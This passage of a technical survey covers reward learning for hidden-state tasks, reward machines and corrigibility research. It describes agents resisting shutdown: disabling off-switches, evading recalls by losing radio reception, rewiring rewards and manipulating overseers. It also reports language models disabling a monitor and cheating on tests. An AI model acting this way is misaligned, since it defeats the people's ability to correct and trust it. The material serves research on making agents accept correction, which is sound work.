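Suppose an evaluator scores the truck's trips from written reports, without seeing the heat labels. The features are "delivered" and "delivered spoiled", with weights 1 and −2, which gives a good delivery +1 and a spoiled one −1. If the report mentions no alarm, the evaluator thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the delivered load was spoiled and gives the trip 0.9. If it mentions an alarm, the evaluator puts the chance at 50 per cent and gives the trip 0. A designer who knows these beliefs can solve

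w_1 + 0.05 w_2 = 0.9

w_1 + 0.5 w_2 = 0

and recover the weights exactly. The evaluator was never certain about a load, and the beliefs need not even be accurate. Perhaps only 20 per cent of the deliveries with an alarm are really spoiled. The calculation still works, because it uses what the evaluator thought.

If no report contains an alarm, the designer has only the first equation. Weights of 0.9 and 0 then fit as well as 1 and −2, but a controller trained with 0.9 and 0 would deliver every load, including spoiled ones.

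Lang and Forré prove more generally that the designer can recover the return function if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator believes in after some observation. In the example, weighted sums of the believed combinations (1, 0.05) and (1, 0.5) give both (1, 0), a good delivery, and (1, 1), a spoiled one.

The designer still has to know the evaluator's beliefs. If the designer wrongly thinks that an alarm makes the evaluator 30 per cent sure of spoilage instead of 50, the inferred weights are 1.08 and −3.6, and a spoiled delivery gets −2.5 instead of −1. In practice, designers do not know which features an evaluator uses. Lang and Forré therefore look for models that cover the true one, meaning that they can represent every return function possible under the true model, along with the feedback it would produce. If a covering model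 also meets the condition for recovery, the designer can use it in place of the true one. A model covers the true one when a linear map turns its features into the evaluator's in a way that agrees with the evaluator's beliefs.

Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they have not tested the idea. Interpretability researchers have found that linear maps can extract many human-understandable concepts from these representations. A long list of features is more likely to include what the evaluator cares about, but the feedback must then vary in more ways to determine all the weights.

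### Judging short clips

Evaluators often compare short clips instead of whole runs, and their choices then depend on what they expect to happen next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and gets a reward of −1 per step. Clip A shows one step to the left, towards the edge of the grid, and clip B shows two steps towards the treasure. A has the higher total reward, −1 against −2. Most people would prefer B because it makes progress, but someone who thinks that a robot leaving the grid on the left comes back on the right may prefer A.

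Marklund and Van Roy compare three models of how people score a clip.

| Score | Formula | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) | ignores what the evaluator expects next |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)] | recovers the right goal only if the evaluator's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(last state) | has to learn V as well |

In the cumulative advantage, Q is the best return obtainable after the action, and V is the best return obtainable from the state. If the evaluator wrongly thinks that the grid wraps around, and the learner uses the correct grid, the learner can explain the preference for A only by inferring a large reward on the left. In the bootstrapped return, V is whatever the evaluator expects to gain after the clip ends, whether or not that expectation is correct. The learner can then account for the mistake in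 V without changing r.

They prove that this separation works if a per-step reward can represent the evaluator's preferences over infinite runs, and if the evaluator prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it. The imagined future must also have long-run state frequencies that do not depend on where it starts. Under these conditions, whenever r and V reproduce the evaluator's choices, r is a correct reward.

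In a simulation, two evaluators wanted a robot to reach a corner of a 5 × 5 grid, but only one knew that the robot could not pass through walls. Each compared random three-state clips that ended in different states. The method recovered the same reward from both evaluators, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when V varied more between states, and faster when both clips ended in the same state, because V then cancels out.

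This method assumes a Markovian reward. In the truck example, the expected value of the rest of the trip also depends on whether the hold has ever been hot. V would need that memory as an input, and two clips that end at the same temperature could have different values.

### From video scores to reward machines

Models that relate images or video to language can replace some of the human judgements. In 2022 Fan and colleagues introduced MineCLIP, a model trained on YouTube videos of people playing the video game Minecraft and on what the players said. It rates how well a 16-frame clip matches a piece of text, so an agent told to shear a sheep could use the rating as its reward. The rating can reflect a movement that no single image shows, but it doesn't depend on anything that happened before those 16 frames.

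*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a reward machine to keep track of the past. A language model generates the machine and the events it uses from a description of the task. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, then acts as the labelling function by identifying which events are true in each image.

They first tested whether the generated machines were correct. In ten attempts at each of 12 tasks, 114 of the 120 machines gave the same result as an expert's machine on every sequence of events. The other six were malformed, which a designer could probably detect before training. When the language model received the experts' list of events, all 120 were correct. The task descriptions spelled out the order of steps and any forbidden objects, so the test does not show how well the method handles vague descriptions.

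Parac, Ziakas and colleagues tested learning by training agents from recorded runs, using the experts' machines and events. They compared this with imitating the recorded behaviour and with asking the vision-language model to judge progress or success on the whole task. In a simple grid world, agents with a machine succeeded in 95 to 100 per cent of runs, while no other method scored above 34 per cent on any task. In a 3D world seen from the agent's viewpoint, agents with a machine succeeded in 56 to 93 per cent of runs, compared with at most 44 per cent for the other methods.

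The third setting was a simulated robot arm, where the vision-language model made more labelling mistakes. The method handles these by extending the independent updating described earlier with measured error rates for each event and knowledge of which events can occur together or must come first. For example, if a drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, a false report that it is open cannot complete the task too early. The table gives success rates.

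| Task | Best method without a machine | Labels taken as correct | Independent updating | Full method | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both, then lock both | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

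The full method did about as well as using the true labels on every task except closing and locking. Only that task required the model to recognise a closed drawer and a closed window, which it did least reliably. An extra reward for progress towards the next event sometimes sped up learning in the grid world, but had little effect on the final results.

The designer still needs some correctly labelled runs to measure the error rates. The method also works only for events visible in an image. A camera in the truck's hold would not reveal the temperature unless a thermometer or heat label was in view.

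### Recognising subgoals in images

Choi, Jeong and Han (2026), in *Subgoals as Compass*, build a reward from example images without training a new reward model. They divide an expert's run into an ordered series of stages and label a few images from each. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, then estimates the probability p(n | o) that the current image o belongs to stage n. The reward is

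Σ w_n p(n | o)

where later stages have larger weights w_n. An image that resembles none of the examples earns nothing.

In Choi and colleagues' main test, an agent on a small grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. With 20 stages and two example images for each, the agent reached nearly perfect success within a million steps. A reward based on the agent's true distance from each subgoal took longer to produce similar results. Rewards that measured how well the image matched a text description failed, whether the text described the final goal or each stage. Choi and colleagues conclude that the reward also has to reflect small visual differences between stages, which text alone did not capture.

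With this method, a simulated humanoid never learned to stand up from the floor, although the estimated stages looked plausible. Some irrelevant positions looked enough like the examples to earn rewards, and there were too many possible positions to explore.

The reward also depends only on the current image, so the stages of a task must be visible in it, as an open door is. Parac, Ziakas and colleagues measured how much this matters for a different method, in which a vision-language model estimates progress from shuffled images. The task was to reach a triangle and then a circle. On perfect runs, the correlation between the estimates and the true order of the images was 0.54. It rose to 0.88 when objects turned yellow after a visit, so that each image showed what the agent had already done. The correlation was 0.99 when a separate check found the moment the agent reached the triangle and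 the model judged the two parts of the run separately.

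## What follows from saying that an agent has a trajectory-level goal

If we know only that an agent has a goal for whole trajectories, we can predict almost nothing about what it will do, because every behaviour fits some reward on histories.

### A reward that fits any behaviour

Let π be any deterministic policy, however pointless. Define a reward on complete histories:

R_π(h) = 1 if a_t = π(h_t) at every step t, and 0 otherwise

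An agent that follows π always scores 1. Any policy that might deviate from π scores less on average, so π is the only optimal policy under R_π.

Some researchers had argued that a highly intelligent agent must act as if it maximised expected utility, and that such agents are dangerous. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* recounts how Rohin Shah answered them with this observation, which others had made before. He replied that a creature that merely twitches also maximises expected utility, for a suitable utility function. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't exclude R_π, since they allow utility to be any function of the history.

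Policies that choose at random are a partial exception. Such a policy is a mixture of deterministic policies and its score is the average of theirs, so it can be optimal only if all the policies in the mixture have the same score.

### Behaviour that follows noise

R_π depends on the agent's observations. A trajectory reward R(τ) cannot, so it fits fewer policies.

Suppose the vaccine truck has a faulty dashboard light that turns red or green each hour with equal probability, whatever else happens. The controller delivers if the last colour is green and discards the load if it is red. To see whether this can be optimal under some R(τ), imagine that someone drew all the colours before the trip. Since they have nothing to do with the hidden states, this changes no probabilities. For each sequence of colours c, the controller's policy π becomes a policy π_c that ignores the light and follows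 a list. Therefore

J(π) = Σ_c P(c) J(π_c)

The value of following the light is an average of the values of what the controller does on red and what it does on green. This average can equal the maximum only if both values do, and then ignoring the light and always doing either one is optimal too. The same argument applies to any part of an observation that is pure noise.

A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so the claim that an agent maximises some trajectory-level reward R(τ) does not constrain the agent's behaviour unless R must make that behaviour strictly better than the alternatives.

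The result also depends on what the modeller counts as part of the state. If the hidden state includes the colour of the light, R can reward delivering on green, and the light is no longer noise. An agent may also follow noise because it wrongly believes the noise carries information.

Finally, the argument assumes that the agent can remember its history. Cifuentes gives an example in which two states look alike but require different actions to reach the goal. A deterministic policy without memory never reaches it, while one that acts at random eventually does. An agent without memory could use a flickering light as its source of randomness. With memory, it could simply take one action and then the other.

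### Restricting the goals

Excluding noise still leaves many odd goals, so defenders of the idea that capable agents have goals usually restrict it further.

One option is to allow only simple rewards. The definition of R_π contains the whole policy, so it is no shorter than a description of the behaviour. If each step has two possible readings, a policy that follows no rule needs a table with about 10^90 entries to cover 300 steps. By contrast, the clinic's goal needs a machine with two states, while the best policy for long trips needs one with 58, so the goal explains the behaviour more briefly than a list of actions would. But some simple goals, such as "always take the first action on the list", need no planning, so simplicity alone does not make an agent goal-directed.

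Another option is to score only the final state. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* starts from an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) about agents with preferences over future states of the world. Suppose a trader prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. After three trades, the trader has the original fruit and three cents less. This is a mistake if only the final state counts and money is worth something, but not if the trader values going round in circles. The argument therefore needs a separate reason to think that the agent cares about outcomes.

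Training may supply that reason. If developers reward agents for results, as with the software agents scored by tests, training will tend to remove habits that waste resources. AI Impacts describes coherence as a force towards goal-directed behaviour. The axioms alone could not establish this, because it is a claim about how agents come about. Restricting goals to final states also excludes some goals that people have, such as "the hold was never hot" when nothing on arrival records the heat.

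A third restriction is that the same reward must fit the agent's behaviour in many environments. This seems to me the most useful one in principle.

If the truck's sensor becomes less accurate, an agent with the clinic's goal starts delivering the load after a hot reading followed by a cold one. Under R_π, the agent would keep discarding it, because the history is the same. Watching how the agent behaves with sensors of different accuracy can therefore distinguish the two explanations, which is impossible with a single sensor.

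### Competence at many goals

A stronger conclusion holds for an agent that can pursue many different goals on request. An earlier theorem showed that one can reconstruct how an environment works from such an agent's choices, provided the agent sees the full state and never acts at random. Cifuentes shows that neither condition is needed.

The goals are temporal-logic formulas about hidden states and actions. The basic ones require a state and action from a given set to occur now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals put these in sequence and can join several sequences with "or". The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other.

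The agent need not be perfect. For every goal whose sequences have up to 2n + 1 parts, and from every starting state, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is below 1/2. One can then estimate any transition probability p with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p)L/n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

For p = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, this is about 0.06 with n = 100 and 0.015 with n = 1,000.

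The method is to offer the agent a choice of two bets and watch its first action. Suppose someone wants to know how often a cold hour in the truck is followed by a hot one. The goal is to do either of these:

- flag the first hour, and have at most k of the first 100 cold hours that the controller passes be followed by a hot hour
- pass the first hour, and have more than k of them be followed by a hot hour

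The true probability is 0.1, so the number of hot hours is usually near 10. A perfect agent passes the first hour for every k up to 9 and flags it from k = 10 onwards, which gives an estimate of 0.09. An agent with δ = 0.2 may choose wrongly when the two bets are nearly equal, but its answers still put the estimate between 0.08 and 0.10. With δ = 1/2 the method fails, because an agent that always chooses by tossing a fair coin would qualify, and its choices would reveal nothing about the probability.

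For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also gives a method that needs only a choice between two sequences. One could ask the agent to bet either that the next passed cold hour is followed by a hot one, or that none of the next m is. A perfect agent switches its bet between m = 21 and m = 22, which puts p between 0.0995 and 0.103.

The sensor doesn't affect the main result because these goals have no deadline. A controller that passes and flags hours at random will eventually pass 100 cold ones, whether or not it can tell which hours were cold. After the first action, acting at random is as good as any other policy, so the agent only needs to know which bet is more likely to succeed.

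The theorem therefore holds even if every state looks the same, and the agent may never find out whether it has succeeded. In the earlier example with five positions, suppose the agent starts in the middle, tries to move right three times while its sensor fails, and then reads "middle". If moves work half the time, the agent is as likely to have reached the right-hand end and come back, which achieves the goal, as never to have left the middle.

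Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick, since acting at random would no longer be best. The result also does not carry over to goals about observations, because an agent that always sees the same thing can pursue those goals optimally without knowing anything about the world. The theorem concerns what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. It does not show that the agent stores the probabilities in any recognisable form. An agent with a single trajectory-level goal need not meet the theorem's conditions.

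### Accepting shutdown and correction

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts shutdown and correction. Soares and colleagues set out the usual requirements in 2015. The agent should shut down when asked, neither prevent nor provoke the request, make sure any agents it creates behave the same way, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

Suppose a dispatcher randomly recalls the truck by radio on 20 per cent of two-hour trips, and a recalled trip scores 0. Leaving the radio on gives the controller an expected score of 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.51, while switching it off gives 0.64. If the controller switches the radio back on before arriving, the final state doesn't show that it was ever off. A trajectory reward can subtract 1 from the score of any trip on which the controller touched the radio, and the controller will then leave it on.

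*Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, by Alex Turner (TurnTrout), examines an agent without such a term. The agent starts in one of three rooms and earns a reward that depends only on the room it ends in. It can disable correction and move freely, or let people send it to a room of their choice. It has a reason to disable correction unless they choose a room with the highest reward. For it to accept correction to any of the three rooms, all three rewards must be equal, which leaves the agent with no preference among the rooms.

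If the reward also depends on whether people corrected the agent, every corrected ending can score higher than every uncorrected one. The agent then accepts correction, but it will manipulate people into correcting it if they would otherwise have left it alone. A reward on the whole trajectory can instead penalise the act of disabling correction. TurnTrout regards this as a "hacky prohibition" and notes that manipulation can still tie for the highest reward.

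A penalty for touching the radio has the same weakness in the truck example, because the controller could still avoid a recall by driving through a valley with no reception. A comment on *Consequentialism and corrigibility* points out that earlier work on corrigibility already defined rewards on histories. Defining rewards this way allows for a solution, but someone still has to find the right reward.

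### An impossibility result and its assumptions

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that no single reward can meet all five requirements across a certain class of POMDPs. Three features define the class:

- an action OFF, after which every reward is 0
- an action REWIRE, after which every reward is a constant more than twice the largest ordinary reward
- some catastrophic states with positive rewards

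An agent that expects a positive return from continuing will not choose OFF. It will choose REWIRE whenever it can. For example, if ordinary rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.9, its return is at most 10 without tampering, but 21 if it rewires its reward to 2.1 per step. If a large reward lies beyond a catastrophic state, the agent will pass through that state to get it.

Nayebi adds that the result extends easily to non-Markovian environments if the agent's belief is replaced with its history. In this extension, however, the rewards after OFF and REWIRE are still the same constants, so the reward cannot respond to the tampering even though the environment can depend on the past. A trajectory reward that gives 0 to every run containing REWIRE is outside the theorem, and an agent that maximises it has no reason to rewire anything. The same is true of a trajectory reward for shutting down on request.

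The assumption is reasonable for an agent that values whatever signal arrives through its reward channel, but not for one that ranks trajectories by a fixed function R, because changing the channel does not change R. The theorem therefore does not show that trajectory-level goals are incompatible with corrigibility.

Nayebi's own remedy supports this reading. It adds up five utilities, each a function of a history that includes the hidden state:

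U = α_1 U_1 + α_2 U_2 + α_3 U_3 + α_4 U_4 + α_5 U_5

Nayebi's objective has five parts. From highest weight to lowest, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects and doing the task. If the task utility lies between −1 and 1 and every side effect incurs a full penalty of 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are large enough that the best policy in a single round always waits for approval and tells the truth. The weighted sum is still one number for each history, although Nayebi presents the separate parts as an alternative to a single reward.

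The guarantee for several rounds is weaker. It holds only if the agent gains more from behaving well now than it could ever gain later, which is impossible when the discount factor γ is 1/2 or more unless the designer also limits later rewards. With γ = 1/2, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its value.

### Compensating the agent

A designer can remove an agent's motive for interference instead of forbidding it. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), which builds on earlier work by Stuart Armstrong, describes several ways to do this in a POMDP with rewards defined on the agent's history.

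The running example is a robot at a concert. At the door it gives wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, and later it earns rewards for serving people with wristbands. It soon gives everyone a wristband. One remedy is to base the later reward on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. Another is to count only guests whose ID a human happens to check, where the robot cannot influence who gets checked. With either remedy, the robot does best to give wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are old enough.

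For a change of goal, the method is a one-off payment at the moment of the change. If the change comes after history h, the payment is

C(h) = V_old(h) − V_new(h)

where V_old is what the agent expected to earn under its old reward and V_new what it expects under the new one. The agent then has nothing to gain or lose from the change.

For the truck, a recall should give a reward of 0.78 after a cold first reading and 0 after a hot one, because those are the values of carrying on. If the reward were fixed at 0.64, the controller would still try to avoid a recall after a cold reading and would try to provoke one after a hot reading. The reward therefore has to depend on the history, and whoever calculates it needs the right model of the truck and its sensor.

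Indifference also has a drawback. If a controller doesn't care whether the dispatcher recalls it, it has no reason to repair a broken radio. Nayebi objects that methods for making an agent indifferent do not ensure that it is honest or that any new agents it creates will accept shutdown.

*The shutdown problem* proposes training agents to have no preference between trajectories in which shutdown comes after different lengths of time. This drops the completeness axiom, so the agent has no single ranking of all trajectories. No trajectory reward can represent its preferences, because rewards are numbers and any two numbers can be compared.

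### Scoring actions as if the agent had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes how to convert an existing goal into one under which the agent accepts updates, including shutdown. Every action includes the option to refuse an update without penalty. The new reward for action a is the return the agent would expect under the original goal if it took a and refused all updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses, and its discount factor is 0, so rewards for later actions under the new goal do not affect its choice.

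Suppose the route through the valley costs the truck 0.04 in spoiled vaccine, and the bonus is 0.01.

| Choice | Expected score under the original goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| usual road, refuse recalls | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| usual road, accept recalls | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| valley, refuse recalls | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| valley, accept recalls | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The controller now takes the usual road and accepts recalls. Nobody had to anticipate the valley, since any way of avoiding a recall that loses reward is worse than refusing the recall, which loses none. Ways of avoiding updates without losing reward remain a problem, as Hudson acknowledges.

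Hudson proves that the new goal does not reduce the agent's performance before an update arrives, as long as the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal. The result extends to POMDPs if the agent always knows which goal it has. The proof treats the agent's belief as the state, so if the goal depends on the past, the belief would also have to cover the reward machine's state.

The new reward depends only on the current situation and action, but it contains predictions about the environment, so it changes when the environment does. It avoids the difficulty with the three rooms because it is no longer a fixed score for outcomes.

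Hudson tested the method on a grid where the agent had to cross two tiles that usually triggered a shutdown. One represented an approved shutdown channel and the other an unapproved one, and a button could disable each. The agent was supposed to disable the unapproved tile and accept shutdown from the approved one. The table gives the percentage of 64 training runs that produced each behaviour towards the approved tile when both tiles were active.

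| Training method | Accepted shutdown | Refused it | Pressed the button to disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hudson's transformation | 89 | 0 | 3 |
| Standard reward | 6 | 78 | 11 |
| Small extra reward for shutdown | 6 | 78 | 11 |
| Large extra reward for shutdown | 9 | 75 | 11 |
| No option to refuse | 0 | 0 | 63 |

The tile sent a request only 90 per cent of the time, so 89 per cent is close to the maximum. Without the option to refuse, most agents disabled the tile instead. When both tiles were inactive, agents with the transformed goal always reached their target.

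In another grid, an agent collected fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit triggered an update that made the agent collect only ripe fruit. With many fruit on the grid, the standard agent refused 95 per cent of updates, while the agent with the transformed goal accepted 98 per cent. A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well, but that agent often ignored ripe fruit next to it to trigger an update.

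Hudson also described the transformed goal to three language models in a prompt. The models had to pass programming tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they intended to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time with the original goal and 1 per cent with the transformed one. With the transformed goal, they still tried to cheat in 92 per cent of cases, since the transformation only stops the agent from resisting correction and leaves the original goal's faults in place.
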